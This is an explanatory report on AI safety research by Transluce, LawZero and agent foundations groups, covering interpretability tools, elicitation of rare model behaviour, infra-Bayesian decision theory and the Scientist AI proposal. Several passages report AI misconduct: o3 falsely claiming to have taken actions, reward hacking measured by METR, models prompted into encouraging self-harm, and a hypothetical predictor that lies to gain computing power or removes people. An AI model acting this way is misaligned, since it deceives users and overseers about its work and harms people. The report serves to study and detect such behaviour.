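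In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tried to make the data more realistic while keeping the known answer. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea nudged its internal activity in one of eight directions. At each token, the active direction had a 5% chance of moving to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on about 102 million tokens of this text, and a second one on similar text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. Jerpelea tested how well a linear map could recover the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew how the text had been made.

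| | Fit to the ideal beliefs (R²) | Correct guesses of the active direction |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the ring | 0.49 | 58% |
| Network trained on random jumps | 0.41 | 52% |
| Ideal observer | 1 | 76% |

Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, so the first network clearly tracked the hidden variable. Most of its success came from recognising the direction in the text itself, which the second network could also do. Only the small gap of 0.08 depends on knowing how the hidden variable moves. The ring also appeared in how the first network arranged the eight directions. The true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, but it accounted for only 38% of the variation.

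Jerpelea acknowledges that the experiment shares a weakness with Simplex's work, because in both the network found a structure that a researcher had put there. To avoid this, Jerpelea proposes that researchers choose a variable that already exists in language, such as syntax, and estimate from a real training corpus how it changes from word to word. They would then predict the geometry it should have in a model trained on that corpus, and check the prediction.

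## Transluce: using AI to examine AI, and tests of deployed models

Simplex can predict the shape of a network's beliefs, but only when researchers know the process that produced its data. Transluce's founders had no comparable theory of what a trained network should contain, and they planned to train AI agents to find out.

### The founding idea

In their founding letter, Transluce's founders, Steinhardt and Schwettmann, described a model's internal activity as megabytes of arbitrary numbers. They added that the range of possible behaviour grows combinatorially with the prompts, and that the training data are on the scale of the internet. People cannot read that much, but software can learn from it. Researchers can train a model to describe part of a network by checking its descriptions against the network's recorded activity, so a larger network also supplies more training material.

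Transluce wants to apply the "bitter lesson" to AI oversight. The lesson, a common view among AI researchers, is that simple methods that use more data and computing power end up beating methods that experts design by hand. Companies have applied it to make AI more capable. Transluce hopes to build AI assistants that outperform people at the narrow job of helping people notice what other AI systems are doing.

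The founders planned to start with models whose parameters anyone can download, let outsiders criticise the openly released tools, and then take the improved methods to AI companies and governments. A reader of the letter objected that the public would "Goodhart" any metric it received, meaning that the metric would stop being reliable once people aimed at it. A tester who keeps the test private at least knows how many attempts a company has made. With a public test, a company could privately try 20 versions of a flawed model and report only one that passed. If each version had a 10% chance of passing, the chance of at least one pass would be 88%. Transluce's later tools are harder to game because they write new prompts instead of using a fixed list, though a company could still train its model against them.

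### Describing neurons

The first tools dealt with neurons, the individual units inside a network whose activity changes with each token. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of a much smaller model. The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, the technique worked badly on larger models, and GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's.

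Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, improved on the method and applied it to all 458,752 neurons of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of chats and web pages, and save the passages on which a neuron is most active.
2. Ask a language model to write many different descriptions of what those passages have in common.
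3. Give each description to a second model, the simulator, which predicts how active the neuron will be at each token of passages that the describer did not see. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity, where 1 is perfect.
4. Keep the best description, and use the winners to train a better describer.

Writing many descriptions matters because most are bad. For one neuron in the last layer, five descriptions scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The low-scoring ones referred vaguely to technical terms and official documents. The best one identified word fragments that the neuron responds to, such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB".

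The researchers compared the automatic descriptions with ones written by four people. The most successful of the four, an expert from the research team, described 100 randomly chosen neurons and could use the simulator to revise each description. The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for the expert's, and scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons. The comparison favoured the automatic system because it chose from 25 attempts per neuron while the expert averaged three, and because the researchers had trained the simulator on descriptions from a similar system. With a simulator that had no such training, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, but the automatic descriptions still scored higher on 65 of the 100 neurons.

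The project cost about $21,000, or under five cents a neuron, clearly less than expert labor would have cost. One person working at the expert's pace of 3.6 minutes per neuron would have needed about 27,500 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work.

A score of 0.61 is a correlation that accounts for only about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activity. Choi and colleagues tested the descriptions mainly on passages that excite a neuron strongly, so the results reveal little about what it does the rest of the time. Descriptions may also score well with the simulator even if people would not find their wording informative. The descriptions cover when a neuron is active, but not how the network uses it to reach a decision.

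### The Monitor interface

Transluce built the descriptions into Monitor, an interface that shows which neurons contributed to a model's reply, in groups that an AI assistant has labelled. The user can strengthen or suppress a group and run the model again.

A reader of the founding letter tried this on letter counting, a well-known weakness of language models. The reader asked Llama how many times the letter "r" appears in "berry", and it answered zero. Monitor showed that neurons related to currency and Indian cities were active, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed them, the model gave the right answer, two. The reader changed the network and saw its answer change, which is better evidence than a plausible label for the neurons. But this was one question, and a user who tries many groups of neurons may eventually find one that fixes an answer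 for the wrong reason. Nobody checked whether the suppression caused errors elsewhere.

Choi and colleagues report that users of the interface found previously unknown false associations behind some of Llama's failures. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content. These neurons could have several functions, in which case a short label will sometimes be misleading.

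### Training models to describe themselves

Writing and scoring dozens of descriptions per neuron is laborious. A model might instead learn to describe directly what a piece of internal activity represents. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a collaboration between Transluce and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) investigated what they called the privileged access hypothesis, the idea that a model learns to do this better for its own activity than for another model's.

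Transluce researchers started with features that sparse autoencoders had found in Llama-3.1-8B, along with existing descriptions of them. They inserted each feature into a second model, the explainer, where a word would normally go, and trained the explainer to produce the description. They then tested it on features it had not seen and on whole internal states, which are harder to describe because they mix many features.

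| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Match with existing descriptions | Fit on whole internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, about nine times larger, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another company, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
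| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Another language model assigned the scores in the first column, which are out of 100, and agreed with human graders 81% of the time. The second column shows a simulator's correlation multiplied by 100.

The 70-billion-parameter model explained Llama-3.1-8B worse than Llama-3.1-8B explained itself, and much worse on whole states. That supports the hypothesis, but Llama-3-8B, a different model, explained Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B did (second row). Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that how well one model explains another depends on how similar their internal activity is. The 70-billion-parameter model needed an added layer to translate between the two models' formats, and when the researchers started that layer from random values, the model's fit on whole states fell to 12.6. The small model's advantage may therefore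 come less from anything like introspection than from not needing that layer.

Familiarity still helps when training data is limited. With 1,024 training features per layer, 0.8% of the total, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%. Good descriptions are expensive, so a method that needs few of them could be applied to many more models.

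Two further experiments examined what causes a model's decisions, rather than what it represents. In one, the researchers gave a model the words "Paris is the capital of", replaced part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed from France to Italy. In the other, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether the model's answer changed. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether its own answer would change in each case.

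| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Swapped activity: fully correct | Hints: fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The hint experiment is directly relevant to honesty. The researchers chose questions so that the hint would change about half of the answers, but before the training, Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Asking a model why it gave an answer is therefore a poor way to learn the reason, though training helps. But the training covered only one kind of hint in one kind of question, and the researchers could check the model's predictions by running it twice. It is harder to check whether a model has correctly explained a decision about, for example, whose interests to favour.

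The explainers learned from existing interpretability methods, so they inherit those methods' blind spots. Li, Guo and colleagues say that people must always check these self-descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. They also warn that users may trust a model more because it explains itself fluently, and that a system that understands its own workings could be better at deceiving people.

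*Predictive Concept Decoders* (December 2025) describes a method that needs no labelled examples. The researchers cut passages of web text into a beginning, a middle and an end. An encoder compresses the examined model's activity into a few concepts, and a decoder has to use them to predict the text that follows. If the encoder discards something important, the prediction gets worse, so ordinary text can serve in place of labels. Some concepts fell out of use during training, so the researchers added a penalty to prevent this. Without the penalty, the concepts stopped getting easier to interpret, or got harder.

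The finished assistant answers questions about the model. According to *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page where the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown presents partner organisations, the assistant can reveal things a model hides or fails to report, such as a hint it was told to keep secret. The page says that accuracy and interpretability both improved with more training. But if a fact the network holds has no effect on the next few sentences, it doesn't help predict them, so training does little to make the encoder keep it. A long-term plan to deceive might be such a fact.

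### Searching for rare behaviour

Other Transluce tools examine only a model's replies, not its internals. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained "investigator" models that take a description of a behaviour, such as stating a falsehood, and write prompts intended to make a target model do it. Earlier testers often ran a new search for each behaviour, whereas an investigator learns from many behaviours at once and can then quickly write prompts for an unfamiliar one. The researchers also trained investigators to look for prompting strategies they had not used before, so that they would not keep returning to one weakness and miss others.

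Transluce's investigators induced hallucinations, meaning confident false statements, 85% of the time. The investigators had chosen prompts that worked, so this figure shows that the weakness exists and is easy to find, but doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would run into it.

### The propensity bound

In June 2025 Transluce published a way to close part of that gap. Chowdhury, a Transluce staff member, introduced the propensity bound (PRBO), a variational lower bound on the probability that a model shows a target behaviour. The true probability is at least as high as this bound.

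Suppose that 1 in every 10,000 user prompts belongs to some group, and that prompts in the group trigger the behaviour half the time. The behaviour would then occur for at least 1 in 20,000 prompts, since prompts outside the group may trigger it too. On a service that handles 100 million prompts a day, there would be at least 5,000 cases daily, but a company that tested 1,000 ordinary prompts would probably see none.

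Real investigators do not find neat groups with known sizes. A variational bound handles the general case. Let p(x) be the chance that a user sends prompt x, r(x) the chance that the model then shows the behaviour, and R the overall rate. Let q(x) be the chance that the investigator writes prompt x. In the standard form of such a bound,

log R ≥ E_q[log r(x)] − KL(q‖p)

E_q is an average over the investigator's prompts. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much those prompts differ from the ones users send. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms.

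If the investigator writes only prompts from the group in the example, in the same proportions as users do, the divergence is log 10,000, or 9.21. The average of log r is log 0.5, or −0.69. The bound is −9.90, the logarithm of 1/20,000, so the formula agrees with the simple calculation.

The bound is looser when prompts in the group differ. If half of them trigger the behaviour 90% of the time and the other half 10%, the true contribution is still 1 in 20,000, but the formula gives about 1 in 33,000. The bound is still valid because it underestimates the true contribution.

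Training the investigator on this bound also pushes it towards ordinary-sounding prompts. A prompt that almost no real user would write might trigger the behaviour every time, but the divergence term penalises it heavily. If such prompts made up 1 in 10 million of what users send, they would support a bound of only 1 in 10 million. The group of prompts that triggers the behaviour half the time supports a bound 500 times higher.

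Training is difficult because the behaviour may never occur in the first thousands of attempts, which leaves the investigator with no successes to learn from. Grant Sanderson, who runs 3Blue1Brown, compared this to the sparse-reward problems that the leading companies work on. The PRBO measures how often replies meet a written criterion and how fully they do so, and this partial credit can guide a search before any attempt fully succeeds.

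Transluce applied the method to open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The investigators found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. In one case, Qwen 2.5 14B recommended that a user with writer's block injure themselves. Transluce describes these behaviours as previously unknown, and the companies had not caught them before releasing the models.

The PRBO has two limitations. First, nobody outside the companies knows exactly what users type, so the calculation depends on a model of users' prompts, and if that model exaggerates how common a prompt is, the bound will be too high. Second, a company can use the PRBO to learn that its model has a problem but not to show that there is none, because a figure of 1 in a billion might mean either that the behaviour is very rare or that the investigator searched badly.

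Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues extended the search for unexpected behaviour in *WeirdChat*, a July 2026 catalogue of more than 1,300 behavioural patterns they elicited with automated methods. They argue that such behaviours have become harder to find as models have improved, and often appear only after millions of people have started using a model.

### Reading what agents did

Transluce's tool Docent uses AI to look for patterns across large numbers of transcripts, which record the commands and replies of AI agents as they work through long tasks. Transluce says that more than 25 organisations have used Docent, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and Apollo Research, and that it was part of the safety analysis of Claude 4 before its release. Transluce made these claims in an appeal for donations, though Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind commented on the same page that Docent had been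 influential.

In an example on the 3Blue1Brown page, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Docent traced the drop to time limits, which the instructions never mentioned. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of tasks and the older one in 29%. Transluce concludes that the difference came from time-outs and not performance. Slowness is also a defect for users, but a developer would fix it differently from a loss of skill, and the overall score did not distinguish between the two.

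### The test of o3

Transluce's best-known finding about a single model came from testing a version of OpenAI's o3 before its public release in April 2025. The model persistently told users that it had taken actions to fulfil their requests when it had not. Falsely reporting that it has checked a calculation, for example, can be worse than refusing to check it, because the false report discourages the user from redoing the work.

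Transluce's account for donors establishes that o3 tended to fabricate claims about what it had done, but gives no rate. METR separately tested o3 for three weeks. According to The Decoder, it found reward hacking, in which the model exploits the test to gain its score, in about 1–2% of cases. That percentage does not show how often o3 fabricates, because METR was measuring cheating on tasks rather than whether the model told the truth about its actions.

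Users reported similar problems after the release. In April the blogger thezvi collected complaints in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, including one from Peter Wildeford, who found o3 smarter than any other model he had used but said it tried to slip invented information into his email drafts. Complaints come from people who noticed a problem and chose to write about it, so they do not give a rate either, but they make it unlikely that the fabrications were caused only by Transluce's prompts.

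Transluce has also tested models' safeguards against dangerous content and reported failures in every frontier system it examined.

### Research on tools and research on models

Research on a tool, such as the work that produced the 0.61 score for neuron descriptions, tests whether a method of examining AI works, and its result should hold for many models. Research on a model, such as the work on o3's fabrications, uses a method to learn what one system does, and its result may be out of date when the company releases the next version. This distinction does not exactly match the one between foundational work and evaluation, because a new tool may serve either purpose.

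| Output | Question | Systems examined | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron descriptions and Monitor | What does each neuron respond to? | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mostly foundational |
| Self-explanation | Can a model learn to report its own workings? | Mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B | Foundational |
| Predictive Concept Decoders | Can an assistant read a model's activity and answer questions? | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Foundational |
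| Investigator agents and PRBO | How can testers find rare behaviour and limit its rate from below? | Open models, including DeepSeek-V3 | Evaluation method |
| Docent | How can people find patterns in transcripts? | Any agent with transcripts | Evaluation method |
| Tests of o3 and Codex, WeirdChat | What do these models do? | Mainly commercial models | Evaluation |

The self-explanation study is the clearest foundational work, because it tested a general hypothesis about what networks can learn to report. The neuron descriptions are less clearly foundational, because they catalogue one network without explaining how it reaches its decisions. Transluce's studies of small circuits of neurons and of the unstated inferences models make about their users are also foundational.

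Transluce's foundational results come mostly from models with about 8 billion parameters, while the findings that attracted public attention concern much larger commercial systems. This is largely because an outsider can send prompts to o3 and read its replies, but cannot see its neurons. A reader of the founding letter asked how the tools would work on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The elicitation tools could work on these models because they need only a model's replies, but neuron descriptions could not. An independent laboratory that wants to examine the most widely used models is therefore pushed towards evaluation, even if its founders would prefer to study something else.

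Demand also pushes Transluce in this direction, since companies and evaluators already have transcripts to read and releases to test. Transluce recognises that it may build widely used tools that do not "fundamentally change the way we understand AI systems". Its founders had hoped to combine the two sides of the work by letting users search for conversations in which features related to deception are active inside a model but absent from its reply. That would require reliable descriptions of a frontier model's internal activity. Transluce has come closest with the concept decoders, which had success with hidden hints in an 8-billion-parameter model.

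## Theory: agent foundations and LawZero's Scientist AI

Transluce can test a commercial model by prompting it, but researchers who study systems that nobody has built have nothing to test, so they offer definitions, theorems and counterexamples. A good definition turns a vague worry, such as "the AI might want power", into a property researchers can look for. A theorem shows that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, and is useful only if a real system will meet them. A counterexample shows that a plausible plan can fail.

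Counterexamples are often the easiest of these to produce. Suppose engineers reward an AI for the accuracy of all its future predictions and give it no other goal. Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's scientific director, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that even this system could earn more reward by lying now so that people give it more computing power. It could also make the world easier to predict, in the extreme case by getting rid of the people in it. People can see the flaw without running an experiment, but the example does not show how likely a real system is to behave this way.

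### The agent foundations groups

*What's next for the field of agent foundations* uses "agent foundations" to mean something broader than the decision theory and logic associated with MIRI. MIRI's agent foundations team, which disbanded in 2024, was the precursor of the newer groups.

Orthogonal is the oldest of the new groups. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023) explained its plan on 5 May 2023, soon after the group was announced. The founder, Tamsin Leake, wanted to write a mathematical goal that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it, and then design an AI that would accept and pursue it. The leading candidate for this goal was QACI (question-answer counterfactual intervals). Orthogonal chose its research by "backchaining", starting from a remotely plausible story of how the world avoids disaster and working backwards to the first steps. The founding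 announcement forecast significant progress within "months to years" but gave no argument for the estimate. Orthogonal also hoped that AI companies would slow down to give alignment research more time, and wanted to do that research. The 2025 staff estimate of one FTE suggests that little of the hiring Leake had planned took place.

Alex Altair, a former MIRI fellow, leads Dovetail, which had about two full-time staff on average in 2024. It calls itself a research group, so it is unclear whether it is a nonprofit. In *Our research agenda*, Dovetail bets first that researchers can turn many arguments about existential risk from AI into theorems, and second that a system's safety depends largely on general features of its design, such as how strongly it optimises and whether it does so only within a limited domain. Dovetail gives no timeline, but argues that even before anyone has solved alignment,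 precise arguments could help developers coordinate and give regulators firmer grounds. The group admits that its problems have no well-defined success criteria because the field has no agreed paradigm, which makes its progress hard for donors or critics to judge.

CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, separated from ALTER in 2025, but its ideas are older. Kosoy, its research lead and a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, was a research associate at MIRI when she explained her main theory, infra-Bayesianism, to AXRP (2021). CORAL argues that alignment is fundamentally a learning problem because AI systems have to act for their users while knowing only part of what those users want and what other agents will do. It therefore expects better learning theory to help.

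Resolution had announced its Agent Foundations team by early September 2026. Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni are working on what concepts are, on trust and legitimacy, and on better foundations for game theory. Gillen argues that people who build AI, unlike engineers in most fields, cannot reason precisely about situations they have never seen. But he writes that his team's work, like most AI safety work, is "unlikely to be very useful if ASI is developed soon", and he considers delaying or stopping the race to superintelligence a higher priority. The team joined Resolution partly to use AI to speed up its research, though Gillen is unsure how much this will help. These doubts are more credible than Orthogonal's optimism because they go against the team's own interest.

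### Infra-Bayesianism: deciding by the worst case

Kosoy's theory is the most developed of the group's results. A bet on a coin flip illustrates its decision rule. The bet pays 1 on heads and loses 0.5 on tails. If the chance of heads is p, the average payoff is p − 0.5(1 − p), or 1.5p − 0.5.

| Chance of heads | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 |
| 0.7 | +0.55 |

An agent with a single estimate of 0.5 expects to gain 0.25 and accepts the bet. If the agent instead knows only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7, with no grounds for treating any value in that range as more likely than another, it faces Knightian uncertainty. An infra-Bayesian agent calculates each option's worst average payoff over the range and picks the option whose worst case is best. The bet's worst case is −0.05 and declining is worth 0, so the agent declines.

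If the coin is in fact fair, the cautious agent gives up an average of 0.25 each time it declines. The decision also depends heavily on the lower limit of the range. If that limit is 0.34 instead of 0.3, the worst case is +0.01 and the agent accepts.

A Bayesian agent would instead average over the possible values of p. This works well if the agent's list of possible worlds includes the real one, a condition called realizability. An agent in the real world cannot expect to meet this condition, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who play a game and each assume that the other's strategy is on a certain list. A strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on it, and if Bob adopts such a strategy, Alice's assumption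 about him is false.

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be an incomplete description of the world. It assigns to each action a credal set, which is a closed set of probability distributions that also contains every mixture of its members. For example, the distributions for a coin flip with a probability of heads from 0.3 to 0.7 form a credal set. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy include hypotheses that recommend one action in each state and guarantee a minimum average result for it, but leave the effects of every other action unspecified.

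### Learning with incomplete hypotheses

The agent still has to learn which hypothesis is true. Kosoy and Pathak model this as a game. At the start an adversary secretly fixes one hypothesis from a list that the learner knows. Each round then has three steps:

1. The learner chooses an action.
2. The adversary chooses any probability distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that action.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and collects the reward.

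The learner's regret after T rounds is

R = T·V* − (expected total reward)

where V* is the best worst-case payoff available to someone who knows the true hypothesis. The learner does well if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

Suppose the list has two hypotheses about the coin, one with p between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with p between 0.5 and 0.8. Under the first, V* is 0. Under the second, betting guarantees at least 0.25 a round, so V* is 0.25 and a learner that never bets falls further behind every round. A sensible learner starts by betting. If heads comes up at least half the time, it earns about 0.25 or more a round and has no regret under either hypothesis. If the share of heads falls clearly below half, the second hypothesis must be false and the learner stops betting. It never has to find out what p is, and when heads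 is common it doesn't have to identify the true hypothesis either.

Kosoy had already shown, in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), that for a large class of such games a learner can keep its regret roughly proportional to √T, but she did not prove that a computer could do the calculations in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which it can. In this case, actions and outcomes are points in two balls, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome.

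Their simplest learner maintains an ellipsoid of the average outcomes it considers possible. It plays the action with the best worst case within the ellipsoid, repeats it for a block of rounds, and enlarges the ellipsoid if the average result falls outside. Its regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3), while that of a refined version grows like √T. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, total regret over a million rounds is 10,000 for the simplest learner and 1,000 for the refined one. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because the game includes an older problem for which theorists had already proved that limit.

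Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several small generalisations of their case are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance quickly. Exact and fast learning is therefore probably out of reach for richer problems, and applying the theory to them will require approximations or further assumptions.

### Changing plans after new evidence

Kosoy's theory repairs a known defect in worst-case reasoning. In one example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. The agent wins 1 if it is yellow. If it is not, the agent learns this and wins 1 for correctly guessing whether the ball is red or blue.

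Before the draw, the plan "guess blue" wins on every blue or yellow ball, which guarantees a win on 60 of the 90 balls. "Guess red" might win on only 30, so the agent plans to guess blue. After hearing "not yellow", a naive worst-case agent switches to red because there might be no blue balls. It abandons its plan even though the plan had already allowed for hearing "not yellow".

An infra-Bayesian agent keeps track of what it would have won in the cases that the evidence has ruled out. If there are y yellow balls, guessing blue is worth (60 − y)/90 plus y/90 for the yellow cases, which is 2/3 whatever y is. Guessing red is worth 30/90 plus y/90, which may be as low as 1/3. The agent therefore sticks to blue. In the theory's notation, each possible world is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is the stored value from cases that did not happen.

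In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, from universities and institutions outside CORAL, turned these ideas into what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. Their program stores only the corner points of each set of possibilities, since the other points never affect the worst case. It reduces to ordinary Bayesian learning when all the uncertainty can be expressed as ordinary probabilities, which provides a check on the code.

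In a test with Knightian uncertainty, the infra-Bayesian agent had lower worst-case regret than the classical agents, as expected, since it was the only one choosing by its worst case. The result from Newcomb's problem is more informative. In this problem, an accurate predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. The infra-Bayesian agent took only the closed box, which is the more profitable policy. The classical agents did worse because they treat the box's contents as independent of their policy. Both tests used decision problems with no changing states and a handful of outcomes.

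### LawZero's design for a predictor without goals

An infra-Bayesian agent still chooses actions to get what it values. LawZero wants a highly intelligent system that has no such values to pursue. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) breaks agency into the means to act in the world, goal-directedness and intelligence, and proposes limiting the first two while increasing intelligence.

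Bengio traces the danger to the way companies train models today. Models first learn to imitate people, which he thinks passes on human drives such as self-preservation. Companies then reward them for answers that people like, which he thinks encourages flattery and hidden goals. In *Introducing LawZero*, he asks whether it is still wise to imitate humans, with their biases and capacity for deception, as AI approaches or passes human competence.

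The Scientist AI would learn from much the same data in a different form. Software would label most text as a "communication act", a record that a certain person made a certain claim. Only proofs, program outputs and direct measurements would count as facts. The system would then look for the hypotheses that best explain all of this data and estimate the probability that each is true. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation might be that they share a false belief. When a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the question takes the form reserved for facts, so the system should answer with its own estimate instead of imitating what people say.

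The verified facts serve mainly to train the system to distinguish "someone said X" from "X is true". Most of them would concern mathematics and software, while the questions that matter most for safety often concern people. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, assume that the distinction will carry over to questions about people, and say that experiments must confirm this. They also specify what the labelling software must achieve, but do not provide a finished algorithm for it.

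Two further rules are meant to keep the system safe:

- Under consequence invariance, developers train the predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data. They never reward it, or choose between versions of it, according to what happens after people use its answers.
- A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how likely an answer is to cause harm, and withholds the answer if the risk is too far above the risk of staying silent. If the odds of harm are 1 to 1,000 with silence and 1 to 100 with an answer, the difference in log-odds is about 2.3, and the system compares this with a threshold that people have set.

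### What LawZero's theorem guarantees

The central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of fit to the training objective, with each predictor weighted by how often random initialisation would produce it. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share at any level. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. If C were a trillion, the limit would be 1, which is uninformative.

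The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the case for safety depends on whether R and C are in fact small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many wrong safety judgements that fit together. If a plan needed 30 of them, and a random predictor made each with an independent probability of one in ten, the chance of making all 30 would be 10⁻³⁰. But one hidden rule inside a network could produce all 30 errors at once, in which case what matters is how common such networks are. In Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment, most networks learned the cruder of two rules although the data did not favour it, so a rule can be common even when training does not reward it.

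Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because consequence invariance removes any signal that would steer training towards harm. A dangerous predictor could become more common only through an accidental link with something the training rewards. A hidden strategy would also have to appear in the written explanations the system gives for its estimates, or else cause repeated errors that the training objective penalises. They accept that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words. The bracket result is a good reason to measure C and R in small models before relying on the bound, though it does not refute the argument, since those networks had no such penalty for using the wrong rule.

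The theorem does not cover people who misuse the predictor, honest mistakes from too little data, hostile prompts, several predictors that interact, or agents that developers build on top of the predictor. Its guarantee is also relative to the best conclusion the data support, so even an ideal predictor will miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges most of these limits and calls the argument "not an absolute guarantee". The announcement also states that accuracy and safety do not trade off. This goes further than the technical work, in which competitive accuracy depends on separate assumptions.

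### LawZero's plan for a short deadline

Bengio gave 80,000 Hours no date for superintelligence and said that nobody knows how much time is left. He wants a plan that has something to offer whenever the deadline comes:

1. LawZero would continue the training of an existing model with its own objective and data format. This is cheap, but the mathematical guarantee no longer applies, because it requires training from scratch.
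2. It would train small models of under 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size.
3. If the results were good, companies or governments would pay billions for a full-size version.

The early models would serve as guardrails for other companies' agents. Bengio expects the full approach to take much less than a decade because it reuses current networks and training techniques. He also told 80,000 Hours that he had become more optimistic, mainly after about eight months of mathematical work. That work clarified his assumptions but did not include a demonstration at scale, so it is limited evidence about the schedule.

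The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, made the case for patching today's systems by arguing that if patches cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, they would be worth four times as much as a perfect method that removes the last 10%. Bengio replied that the two approaches are compatible and that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable to him. His reply is a good argument for funding LawZero alongside other work, but it is not evidence that the Scientist AI will arrive in time.

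Bengio now thinks that a small group using AI to seize lasting power is probably a greater danger than losing control of AI. His reason is that he can see a technical path to avoiding loss of control, whereas preventing a takeover by people would need international agreements.

### Whether the theory reaches real systems

Critics say this kind of research never affects the systems companies build, and the history of infra-Bayesianism partly supports them. Kosoy and Appel were publishing on it by 2020, but the first program to implement it as a learning agent came in 2026. Aryal and colleagues note how little earlier work had turned the mathematics into agents. Kosoy and Pathak call their result "a small step", and their hardness proofs suggest that the next steps will be difficult.

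The work has also progressed over time from a framework to a learner with guarantees, then to an efficient learner and running code. Kosoy believes that ordinary language models will not transform the world, or will do so only because they are implicitly doing reinforcement learning. If she is right, a theory of how agents learn from rewards is relevant to the models companies already sell. The claim is plausible now that companies train models heavily by reinforcement learning, but nobody has used infra-Bayesian mathematics to predict anything about such a model.

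Simplex offers a partial precedent, because its founders used a theory from physics to predict what they would find inside small transformers. Agent foundations researchers do not yet have a definition of a goal or of a concept that has led them to a measurable prediction about a trained network. Dovetail's third bet, that people will be able to apply its mathematics to the systems society builds, depends on other people's choices as well as on the mathematics.

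Bengio thinks theory can be useful before anyone meets all its conditions, because it shows engineers which shortcuts to avoid. They might accept errors in the data or train for less time than the theorem requires, but they should not let the results of a model's answers influence its training. Preventing this takes small code changes, so a company could make them without waiting for a proof about its own model.

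Under LawZero's plan, outsiders can also check whether the theory helps. If Bengio is right, a model should deceive less and less as LawZero continues its training with the new objective, without losing ability. LawZero has already had trouble measuring ability in its early experiments. Bengio said that most open models lose points on standard benchmarks after even slight further training of any kind, probably because their developers had tuned them to those benchmarks. A drop in scores would therefore not show whether the Scientist AI objective had made a model less capable.

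## Grant records: who paid for foundational work

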